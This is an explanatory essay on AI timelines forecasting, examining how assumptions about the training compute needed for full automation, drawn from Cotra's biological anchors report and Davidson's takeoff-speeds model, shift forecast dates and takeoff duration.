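# How the assumed compute requirement for full automation changes AI takeoff forecasts

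## Training compute, effective compute and the date of full automation

Many AI forecasts start from an estimate of the compute needed to train a system that can do all human mental work. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) ran the same simulation model with two versions of this estimate. Lowering the median estimate by five orders of magnitude moved the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2033.

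Training a modern AI system takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which gradually adjust the system's internal numbers to improve its answers. Each of these operations is a FLOP, and the total over a whole training run is the run's training compute. (Hardware makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed, but here FLOP always refers to a number of operations.) Forecasters write these large totals as powers of ten, so 1e27 is a 1 followed by 27 zeros. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Davidson's two medians, about 1e36 and 1e31 FLOP, are 5 OOMs apart, a factor of 100,000.

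For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of these forecasts. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI statistics, is Grok 4's, at about 5e26 FLOP. Reaching 1e31 through size alone would take a run 20,000 times as large as Grok 4's, and reaching 1e36 would take a run two billion times as large. But developers also keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, and the forecasts count those gains.

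### Effective compute and its base year

Davidson handles better algorithms by treating them as extra compute. If researchers find a method that reaches the same performance with half the operations, every FLOP from then on counts double. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency, and Davidson splits the physical part further, into hardware and money:

effective compute of the largest run = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

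Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth adds when measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). If physical compute grows 4x in a year (0.60 OOMs) and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x (0.48 OOMs), effective compute grows 12x (1.08 OOMs).

The compute needed for full automation falls whenever somebody finds a better training method, so each forecaster measures it against the algorithms of a base year, much as economists state wages in 2022 dollars. One 2022-equivalent FLOP is the amount of training that one operation achieved with the algorithms of 2022. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run of 1e26 physical FLOP in 2024 counts as 9e26 2022-equivalent FLOP, because developers in 2022 would have needed nine times as many operations for the same result.

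The compute requirement is the training compute that would have been enough, with the algorithms of a given year, to produce AI that can do all the tasks in question. Davidson imagines giving the experts of 2020 the necessary computers and two to five years to experiment and design the training run. This assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough in 2020. Anyone who thinks full automation needs an idea nobody had in 2020 cannot give a finite requirement. Since nobody can carry out the experiment, even people who accept the assumption can only spread their probability over many orders of magnitude, and this spread is the requirement distribution.

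The sources disagree about the base year. Davidson refers to 2020 algorithms, while Epoch AI, which coded the model and ran its simulations, describes the same input as "2022 FLOP" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Two years of algorithmic progress multiply efficiency by 1.7 at the pace Davidson assumed in 2023 (a doubling every 2.5 years), or by 9 if efficiency triples every year. A requirement of 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms is therefore somewhat harder to meet than 1e36 with 2020 algorithms, since it equals between 1.7e36 and 9e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The difference is less than one OOM, which is small compared with the 5 OOMs between Davidson's medians.

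It is also doubtful that a single factor can convert one year's FLOP into another's. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from an old training method to a new one as a function of scale: if the old method uses compute C, the new one needs C/f(C) to match it. If f(C) is the same at every scale, one conversion factor works for runs of any size. If it rises with scale, a new method might save a factor of 3 in a small run and a factor of 30 in a huge one, so the conversion factor between 2020 FLOP and 2022 FLOP depends on the size of the run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also raises the possibility that compute requirements fall faster at larger scales, for example at 1e25 FLOP than at 1e21, but it had too little data to test this and assumed a constant rate. The doubt matters most for the high requirement, since 1e36 FLOP is more than nine OOMs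 above the largest known run and nobody has measured an efficiency gain near that scale.

### What counts as full automation

Davidson defines full automation by what AI could readily do, so it can arrive before anybody has deployed the systems. AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and working habits, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. For example, suppose a dental receptionist answers emails from patients who want to move an appointment. An AI system can read the emails, find a free slot and reply correctly, and connecting it to the practice's calendar would take a few weeks and cost less than the receptionist's time. The task is then readily automatable even if the practice never adopts the system, but it would not be if the connection took three years.

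Automating a task across the economy also takes enough computers to replace everyone who does it. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could readily perform every cognitive task, even if there were only enough chips to run one copy. He dates full automation from when there are enough chips to run all the copies needed. The distinction usually changes his results by less than a year. Neither milestone has been reached. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which Kelly Hong gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real work tasks from Epoch, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

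It is unclear which tasks count as "all tasks". In the notes to the report, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. This includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak and second-by-second decisions about how to use the wrench, but not the muscular effort. Epoch's page instead refers to automating "all productive tasks", which, read literally, would include the physical work too. The date would then depend on how fast factories can build robots as well as on training, and would presumably come later.

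Epoch probably used "full economic automation" to mean the automation of cognitive labour only, not physical labour as well. It was describing Davidson's simulations, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account on the model's website, gives the aim as estimating when AI could fully automate cognitive labour. Elsewhere in this literature the phrase may include physical labour, so its scope is worth checking.

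Davidson took his high-requirement distribution from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimated the compute needed for transformative AI. Epoch AI's guide to the report describes this as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. AI could have that effect while people still did some of the work, so Davidson assumed that performing every cognitive task takes an order of magnitude more compute than Cotra's target. Any comparison between a compute requirement for transformative AI and one for full automation needs a similar adjustment.

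Takeoff duration is the number of years from when 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, are readily automatable to when all of them are. Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. He reasons that a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could account for 5%, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so even the 20% starting point represents about $10 trillion of labour a year. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's post on the draft report, uses weights from 2022 in the main text and from 2020 in a note. This difference can change which tasks make up the first 20%, but not what 100% means.

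### The years-to-go formula

With a requirement and a measure of present effective compute in hand, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats the date as a matter of simple division:

years to go = (log10 of requirement − log10 of current effective compute) / OOMs gained per year

The subtraction gives the number of OOMs remaining, and the growth rate determines how quickly they are covered. Both terms must use the same base year. If they do, the choice of year doesn't affect the difference, setting aside the problem of scale.

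This example starts from 1e27 effective FLOP in 2024 and compares two steady growth rates, 2.5x a year (0.40 OOM) and 12x a year (1.08 OOMs). According to the review's figures, the slow rate is somewhat below the 3.6x that early forecasters expected, and the fast rate is slightly above the 10.7x that Epoch has since measured. A requirement of 1e31 is 4 OOMs above the starting point, and a requirement of 1e36 is 9 OOMs above it.

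| Growth of effective compute | Requirement of 1e31 FLOP | Requirement of 1e36 FLOP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 10 years (2034) | 22.6 years (2046) | 12.6 years |
| 12x a year | 3.7 years (2027) | 8.3 years (2032) | 4.6 years |

Raising the compute requirement by 5 OOMs, from 1e31 to 1e36, delays the forecast date of full automation by 12.6 years if growth is slow and by 4.6 years if growth is fast. How much the requirement matters therefore depends on the assumed growth rate. Growth can also matter more than the requirement, since in the table the high requirement with fast growth gives an earlier date than the low requirement with slow growth.

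Uncertainty in OOMs converts to years in the same way. A distribution that extends 3 OOMs either side of its median gives a range of about 7.5 years either side of the median date at the slow rate, and 2.8 years at the fast rate. The discrepancies between the sources have a fairly small effect on the date. Confusing 2020 algorithms with 2022 algorithms shifts it by about 0.6 years at the slow rate, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, and by 0.9 years at the fast rate, with efficiency tripling every year. The extra OOM between transformative AI and full automation adds 2.5 years at the slow rate and 0.9 years at the fast rate.

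Davidson's first estimate of takeoff duration also divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the effective compute needed to automate 100% of tasks and that needed for 20%. His best guess is 4 OOMs, though he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing a 4-OOM gap takes about eight years.

### Why growth may not hold steady

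The formula assumes a constant growth rate. One good reason to expect the rate to change is that AI can speed up its own development. Systems that can do part of the work of designing chips and training methods add to the research effort, and if they also enlarge the economy, there is more money for training runs. In Davidson's simulations, this shortens the time from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5. In the slow row of the table, the last 4 OOMs before 1e36 take ten years. Dividing by 2.5 reduces this to four years and moves the date of full automation from 2046 to 2040.

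Physical limits could slow the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP will likely be possible by 2030. Beyond that scale, delays inside the hardware start to limit training. Developers can hide some of the delay by processing more data in parallel, but this helps less and less past a certain batch size, and larger models need more batches one after another. Epoch AI estimates that these delays cap training runs at between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP with present-day arrangements of chips. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers use more chips.

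Such limits matter much more if the requirement is high. With a training run of 2e29 physical FLOP, better algorithms would have to multiply effective compute by 50 to reach 1e31 effective FLOP, and by five million to reach 1e36. Suppose effective compute grows 12x a year until 2030 and 2.5x a year afterwards. The date for 1e31 stays in 2027, because that requirement is met before growth slows. The date for 1e36 moves from 2032 to 2036, so the 5 OOMs between the two requirements take 8.6 years instead of 4.6.

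## 2020: The first distribution, drawn from brains and evolution

In 2020 nobody had trained anything close to transformative AI (TAI), so nobody could measure how much compute it would take. Biology was the only process known to have produced general intelligence, so *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used it as the starting point for a probability distribution over the compute needed to train TAI with 2020 algorithms.

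The report uses six starting points, or anchors. One is the computation a human brain does as a person grows up, and another is the computation that evolution did to produce humans. A third uses the size of the human genome. The other three estimate the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as the brain, and differ only in how long it takes for the network to get feedback. Cotra gives each anchor its own distribution and a weight, then adds the weighted distributions together.

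### Training a network the size of a brain

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight and share one formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the amount of experience a person processes in one second, such as reading about four words. A data point is one example or one attempt at a task, with feedback on how it went. The horizon length is the number of subjective seconds per data point, or roughly how long the model has to act before it gets feedback.

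The first term comes from the brain. A human brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses (the connections between nerve cells), and each fires 0.1 to 2 times a second, which gives 1e13 to 2e15 signals a second. Converting signals into FLOP requires an assumption about how much arithmetic each one is worth. Cotra takes 1e15 FLOP per second as the central estimate, drawing on Joseph Carlsmith's study of brain computation for Open Philanthropy. She then multiplies this by ten because the AI designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than brains, which gives 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.

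Cotra next estimates the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Typical networks did 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each output, and a model working at human speed might produce 0.1 to 10 outputs a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra settles on about 30, so a model running at 1e16 FLOP per second has about 3e14 parameters.

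Based on experiments with language models, Cotra estimated that the number of data points needed grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data. It also uses ten times as much compute on each data point, so training takes about 63 times as much compute in total. An error of 1 OOM in the brain comparison therefore becomes an error of 1.8 OOMs in the compute requirement. For a model of 3e14 parameters, a reader commenting on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the report's median as 22 trillion data points.

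For the short-horizon anchor, the median horizon is 32 subjective seconds. The total is then:

1e16 FLOP per second × 32 seconds × 2.2e13 data points ≈ 7e30 FLOP

Cotra multiplies distributions rather than single values and reports a median of about 1e31 FLOP. The low-requirement distribution that Davidson used three years later has the same median.

### How the horizon moves the total

The horizon length multiplies everything else in the formula, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible and divides the range into three bands of 3 OOMs each, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year. At those medians, the same brain-sized network needs about 1e31, 3e34 or 1e38 FLOP, a difference of 7 OOMs from the horizon alone.

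The case for short horizons is that much useful work comes in small pieces. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, and most of what a model must learn to handle one, such as writing sensible English, can be learned from feedback on almost every word. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might take most of the training compute, and that learning longer-horizon skills might then take little more.

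The case for long horizons rests on how slowly machines learn. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still far less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Cotra reasons that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as quickly as people do. Training might have to select for that ability directly, by giving the model many long attempts at learning something new and rewarding the successful ones. Evolution selected for quick learning over generations lasting months or years, so she uses similar horizons as the naive default.

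The medium band is a compromise, and it gets the most weight of any anchor. Some valuable work comes in episodes of hours or days, such as a venture capitalist's assessment of a new company. Longer horizons can be shortened if people reward a sensible first step without waiting for the outcome, or if a model builds a long argument out of short steps. A skill learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20, because its quick fighting made up for its mediocre strategy.

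A real training run would mix horizons, which makes the average very hard to guess. In one of Cotra's simple models, developers spend a fraction *q* of the data on skills that take a second, the same fraction of what remains on skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody has measured *q*, and the average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 but 4.4 years if it is 0.2. That difference is about 5 OOMs, as large as the gap between Davidson's two medians.

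Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that horizon length cannot in practice be used to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. Horizons are hard to measure accurately, and developers can reduce the compute they need by, for example, training on easy tasks before hard ones. The paper describes the evidence as weak, but the neural-network anchors depend more on horizon length than on any other term.

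### A lifetime, a genome and all of evolution

The lifetime anchor requires the least compute. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 1e24 FLOP. That is only ten times the compute DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. But machines have needed far more experience than people. GPT-3's training was equivalent to 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar's to 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also start with some knowledge from evolution, such as what faces look like. To allow for these differences, Cotra multiplies the total by 1,000, a figure she admits is somewhat arbitrary, and gets a median of 1e27 FLOP. She gives the anchor a weight of 5%.

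The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a horizon of one to 32 years but assumes far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information, and evolution produced human intelligence by selecting among genomes, not by setting each synapse. If training only has to find that much information, it needs much less data, and the median compute requirement falls to 3e33 FLOP.

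Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design a network so compact, since each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations a second. She finds it more plausible that the genome indicates how much of an ordinary network's training must have a long horizon, but she also has evidence against this. Her neural-network formula implies that training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person would cost about $200 million, which could explain why nobody had done it. The genome hypothesis implies a cost under $3 million, yet researchers had tried to build such quick learners without success. She gives the hypothesis a weight of 10%.

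The evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. Nervous systems have existed for about 1e16 seconds. Cotra assumes an average population of 1e21 animals, each with about the computing power of a tiny worm, 1e4 FLOP per second:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP per second = 1e41 FLOP

Engineers should be able to produce intelligence with less compute than evolution used, because natural populations are larger than the search needs and luck has a large effect on which animals survive. By the evolution anchor's count, AlphaStar's entire training run used less compute than one second of evolution, yet the program played StarCraft at a professional level. Cotra therefore gives the anchor only 10% weight and puts the chance that about 1e41 FLOP would be enough at about 90%.

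That 90% assumes developers have suitable environments in which to train the model. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* points out that simulating those environments also takes compute. For a language model, the environment is little more than a store of text. To repeat evolution, developers might have to simulate a world rich enough to reward intelligence. The 1e41 covers only the brains, which weakens the anchor as an upper limit.

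### Weights and the evidence from 2020

Each weight is the probability that an anchor describes the smallest amount of compute that would work.

| Anchor | Taken from biology | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by age 32 | 1e28 FLOP, after adjustment | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain's speed | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, genome's size | 3e33 FLOP | 10% |
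| Medium-horizon network | Brain's speed | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain's speed, length of a generation | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all ancestral animals | 1e41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | Nothing | Above the evolution anchor | 10% |

Adding the weights from the top gives 35% before the medium-horizon network is counted and 65% once it is included. The middle of the mixture therefore lies near that anchor, at roughly 1e34 to 1e35 FLOP.

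Cotra adjusts the lifetime anchor to reflect the state of AI in 2020. AlphaStar's training run cost about $1 million, and if a run of that size or somewhat larger could have produced transformative AI, she would expect some company to have done it already. She removes all probability below 1e23 FLOP, leaves the probability above 1e27 unchanged, and reduces the probability in between on a sliding scale. This cuts about 30% of the lifetime distribution and about 10% of the short-horizon one, and the cut raises the lifetime median from 1e27 to 1e28. The other anchors hardly change.

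The sliding scale is sensible because the evidence weakens quickly. At her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a run of 1e26 FLOP would have cost $1 billion. No company had tried a run close to that size, so the absence of transformative AI in 2020 was poor evidence about what such a run could do.

David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in 2020, objected mainly to what he called its ecumenical approach to the anchors. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* discusses how to combine several estimates of the same quantity. Suppose two anchors have medians of 1e31 and 1e38, each with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. If they are independent measurements of one number, Bayesian reasoning combines them into an estimate near 3e34 with a standard deviation of 2.1 OOMs. An equal mixture has about the same centre but a standard deviation of 4.6 OOMs. The mixture is better here because the short-horizon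 and long-horizon anchors make incompatible assumptions about training, so at most one can be right. But it also makes the forecast's centre depend directly on the weights.

Cotra set those weights by judgement. She gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon network or something needing less compute would work, but she could see how somebody else might say one third. Lowering the figure to one third would probably be enough by itself to push the median requirement past 1e38 FLOP.

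Little of the distribution comes from measurement. Biologists have a good figure for the size of the genome and rougher ones for the number of synapses and how often they fire. The brain's speed in FLOP is inferred from such figures. Developers know how much compute and data went into AlphaStar and GPT-3, and experiments show how data needs grow for models far smaller than a brain. The horizon lengths, the factor of 1,000 for a lifetime, and the extra order of magnitude for designs less efficient than brains come from judgement. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that introduced the work, Cotra warned that the particular numbers were still very much in flux.

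### From the mixture to a median of 2050

Cotra's model turns the distribution into dates by comparing it with the largest training run somebody would be able and willing to pay for in each year. A rough calculation for 2050 starts with the 1e17 FLOP that a dollar bought in 2020. If that amount doubles every 2.5 years, it doubles 12 times by 2050 and reaches about 4e20. In the model, spending on one run can rise to about 1% of the largest economy's output, which might be $500 billion by then and would buy 2e32 physical FLOP. If better algorithms also double the value of each operation every 2.5 years, they multiply that total by about 4,000, giving about 8e35 effective FLOP.

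That is a little above the middle of the mixture, so the median date should fall somewhat before 2050. The full model limits how far algorithms can improve, and its median is 2052. The headline forecast was 2050, with medians from 2040 to 2080 judged plausible. If none of the anchors is high enough, the model assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century.

By 2050, spending in this calculation has reached its ceiling, and effective compute grows by only about 0.25 OOMs a year. Each extra OOM of required compute then adds about four years to the forecast, and moving from the short-horizon median to the medium-horizon median adds about 14. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement distribution and relatively little on the growth of hardware, algorithms and spending. Algorithmic progress later proved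 much faster than she had assumed.

### Can a brain set the requirement for a machine?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the comparison with biology. He argued that the brain is one particular design, and an artificial system may work on quite different principles. Depending on its learning method, an artificial system could need far less compute than the brain uses or fail even with far more. Unless there is a reason to expect a stable ratio between the two, knowing how much compute the brain uses doesn't help forecast how much an AI will need.

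In Scott Alexander's account of the dispute, *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Yudkowsky reluctantly offers his own anchor, somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as possible out of its experience. He expects new methods to move AI towards the childhood end. Cotra puts evolution at 1e41 FLOP and childhood at 1e24 FLOP, so a forecaster who accepts both figures still has a range of 17 OOMs to choose from.

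In 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, showed that developers had been making models too large and giving them too little data. With the right balance, they could get a better model from the same compute, which should bring transformative AI closer. But a commenter in an online discussion of the paper pointed out that the finding makes the Biological Anchors date later, because the framework sets the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and Chinchilla implied that a model of that size needs more data. The commenter added that the effect was modest, since Cotra's distribution already allowed for such data needs. Still, the framework ties its forecast too closely to the size of the brain, since more efficient training should not move the date later.

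Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defended the method. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argued that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how people will develop transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses critics had found but still considered the method useful because it could put limits on the date, even if it could not identify the year.

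Anyone who gives a date for transformative AI is also assuming something about what it takes to build. A wide distribution makes that assumption explicit, so other people can change it. Someone who thinks long horizons are unnecessary can move their weight to the short-horizon anchor and see how the date changes, which they can't do with an unexplained guess. This is a good defence of the distribution's width, but a weaker one of its median, which depends on the weights chosen. A forecaster who uses only the median loses most of the benefit Karnofsky describes.

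### What changed in 2022

Two years later, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The first change she lists is to the target, which in 2020 was a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. If those systems made the field ten times faster, they could do the remaining ten years of work towards an automated scientist in one. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and programming offers plenty of quick feedback, so the new target lowered both the model size and the horizon.

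It also weakened the case for long horizons. Cotra now believed the first transformative systems could do without the ability to learn like a person, because models that learned inefficiently could still speed up AI research. She had seen little evidence that training a model to have that ability took less compute than she had thought.

She also gave significant weight to a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of one second. In the worked example above, replacing 32 seconds with one second lowers the requirement from 7e30 to about 2e29 FLOP. Epoch AI expects training runs of that size to be possible by 2030, before counting gains from better algorithms.

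Other changes affected how soon developers could reach a given compute requirement. Cotra had underestimated how many FLOP a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. She also expected that profitable AI products would attract more research money and that AI would do some of the research. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had exceeded forecasters' expectations, but she treated these as smaller reasons to update. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten later noted that none of the changes she listed was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

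The revisions to the requirement came mainly from rethinking what AI would have to do, and little from new measurements of how much compute that would take. Cotra acknowledged that her revisions could be biased. She suspected she was updating too slowly, because a large change would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable. She also noted that most of her social circle expected transformative AI soon, and that she constantly heard criticism that her dates were too late but very little that they were too early.

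## 2023: How the requirement drives a simulated takeoff

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on its own development. Chips and algorithms improve at rates she sets in advance until a training run reaches the requirement. Davidson objected that AI able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks would already be worth trillions of dollars and could do part of the research. His Full Takeoff Model (FTM) simulates the years before full automation in small time steps and includes AI's contribution at each step.

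The requirement therefore affects when full automation arrives, how early AI starts to speed up research, when investors take notice, and how many of the world's chips remain available for a bigger training run.

### One time step

At each step, the simulation first calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. For example, if a company spends $10 billion, a dollar buys 1e18 FLOP and algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2020, the run uses 1e30 effective FLOP.

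The model converts that number into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In the best-guess scenario, Davidson puts all tasks at 1e36 effective FLOP and 20% of them at 1e32. The code fills in the rest of the schedule in fixed proportions:

| Share of tasks AI can perform | Effective FLOP in the largest run |
|---|---|
| The very first | 1e30 |
| 5% | 4e30 |
| 10% | 1.4e31 |
| 20% | 1e32 |
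| 50% | 5e33 |
| 100% | 1e36 |

The $10 billion run barely reaches the bottom of this schedule. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* calls the method for filling in the values "pretty hacky". The model also checks that there are enough computers to run all the copies needed, but training is nearly always the bottleneck for automation.

Automation then raises output in the general economy, hardware research and software research. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives each its own production function, an equation that calculates output from capital, labour and effective compute. Hardware research raises FLOP per dollar, software research raises algorithmic efficiency, and a larger economy has more money to spend on training. The next step starts from these new values, so the largest training run grows and AI can perform more tasks.

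The process has no sudden jumps, but it can go very fast. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

### How much automation adds

Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and total output doubles if AI also doubles output on the tasks it does. By the same reasoning, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − *x*).

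Output can rise further, because companies can run far more copies of an AI system than there were workers. But if AI draws up a thousand building plans a day and people still have to approve each one, most of the plans just pile up. The FTM represents such bottlenecks with a number, ρ (rho), in a standard formula for output:

output = [average over all tasks of (input to the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A more negative ρ means that plenty of one task does less to make up for a shortage of another. Davidson's best guess is −0.5. With unlimited AI, the automated tasks add nothing to the average, because a huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero. If *L* people share the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets an input of *L*/(1 − *x*), and the formula becomes:

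output = [(1 − *x*) × (*L*/(1 − *x*))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = *L* × [1/(1 − *x*)]^(1 − 1/ρ)

When ρ is −0.5, the exponent is 3. Automating a fraction *x* of tasks then multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*), if AI only matches the workers it replaced, and the cube of that number, if AI is unlimited. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64, so most of the acceleration comes late.

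The same reasoning applies to research, which Davidson expects AI to automate somewhat earlier than the general economy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it will have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research. He expects this to make AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

Even with unlimited AI, equipment would limit output and research. Factories need machines and chip designers need laboratories, so the FTM reserves a fixed share of tasks for equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing all the cognitive work, with no extra equipment, would raise world output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce equipment is the computers needed for experiments.

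### From research to better chips and algorithms

The FTM uses one rule for how research turns into progress:

growth of hardware or software quality = *r* × growth of cumulative research input

Each time cumulative research doubles, quality doubles *r* times. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates *r* for hardware from historical data on graphics chips. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending on chip research grew by about 5.4% a year and FLOP per dollar by about 28%, which gives an *r* of 5.2.

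The software figure is much less certain. On ImageNet, a test of image recognition, algorithmic efficiency grew by 52% a year while research on computer vision grew by about 20%, which suggests an *r* of about 2.5. Davidson halves this to 1.25 because, following Cotra, he reasons that researchers improve faster on a benchmark they can test repeatedly than on a system nobody has built. Keeping 2.5 would bring full automation forward by about three years.

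Because the rule uses cumulative research, extra spending takes time to have its full effect. If annual spending on chip research suddenly starts growing at 17% a year instead of about 5%, the stock of research built up over decades takes more than ten years to reach that growth rate.

AI can add to the research input much faster than new staff can. Davidson explains this with a simplified version of the model that leaves out bottlenecks:

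research input = *L*^(1 − *f*) × *C*^*f*

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is the effective compute available to run AI on research, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The growth rate of the input is (1 − *f*) times the growth rate of *L*, plus *f* times the growth rate of *C*. If *C* grows at 100% a year and AI has automated a quarter of the tasks, AI adds 25 percentage points of growth. That is about as much as Davidson expects from rising human investment in software research. Bottlenecks would delay the point at which AI adds as much growth as human investment, perhaps until AI has automated 35% of tasks.

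More effective compute raises *f* by allowing bigger training runs, and raises *C* by providing more computing power to run the trained systems. In the FTM's best-guess scenario, going from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100% takes about 12 years without these effects and five with them.

An unnamed reviewer of the draft tried to estimate how much efficiency gains might rise with scale. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites experiments comparing the transformer, the network design most language models use, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the 0.18 power of training compute. If that held from 1e24 to 1e36 FLOP, the advantage would grow about 150-fold, so one change of design would bring a requirement of 1e36 some 2 OOMs closer than the FTM allows. The 150-fold figure is only an illustration, because it extends a single pair of fitted curves over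 12 OOMs.

### Wake-up

Davidson expects governments and large companies to underestimate AI until it can do a noticeable part of the economy's work. In the FTM, the "wake-up" comes when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which he values at about $3 trillion a year. In 2022, investment in AI was in the tens of billions of dollars.

After wake-up, spending on hardware research grows at 17% a year instead of about 4%, and the human labour in software research grows at 25% instead of about 20%. World spending on AI chips grows at about 22% a year. The share of those chips used in the largest run rises quickly until it reaches a cap. Davidson sometimes says this share triples every year and sometimes gives a growth rate that amounts to a doubling.

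He calls such numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For chip production, he looked at the growth of munitions output in the Second World War, the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC and how long it takes to build a factory. For hardware research, he looked at how fast American research budgets grew after the war. These comparisons give a plausible range, but none involves an industry as complicated as advanced chipmaking growing under such demand.

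Wake-up depends on the share of tasks AI can automate, and the requirement sets the top of the schedule that determines this share. If the requirement falls by 2 OOMs and the gap stays the same, every compute level in the table also falls by 2 OOMs, including the one that triggers wake-up. Investment then starts to accelerate years earlier.

### Evidence for the effective FLOP gap

The effective FLOP gap sets how much less compute AI needs to do 20% of tasks than to do all of them. Nobody could measure it in 2023 because AI was nowhere near doing 20% of the economy's work, so Davidson collected indirect evidence and gave each item a weight from 1 to 5. His best guess of 4 orders of magnitude, and his range of 1 to 8, come partly from a weighted average.

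| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for full automation | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Lowers that limit | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences between kinds of task | About 5 OOMs, at least 3 | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | About 5 OOMs, at least 4 | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size across people | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
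| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller | 4 |

Most of the evidence for a wide gap comes from AI itself. In one extrapolation of how the GPT models improve with scale, they solve the easiest language benchmarks about 4 OOMs before the hardest. Real jobs vary more than language tests, so the gap across the economy should be wider. Some training methods also need far more compute than others. AlphaStar had about as many parameters as the early language model GPT-1, but it needed about 4 OOMs more training compute because it learned by playing StarCraft.

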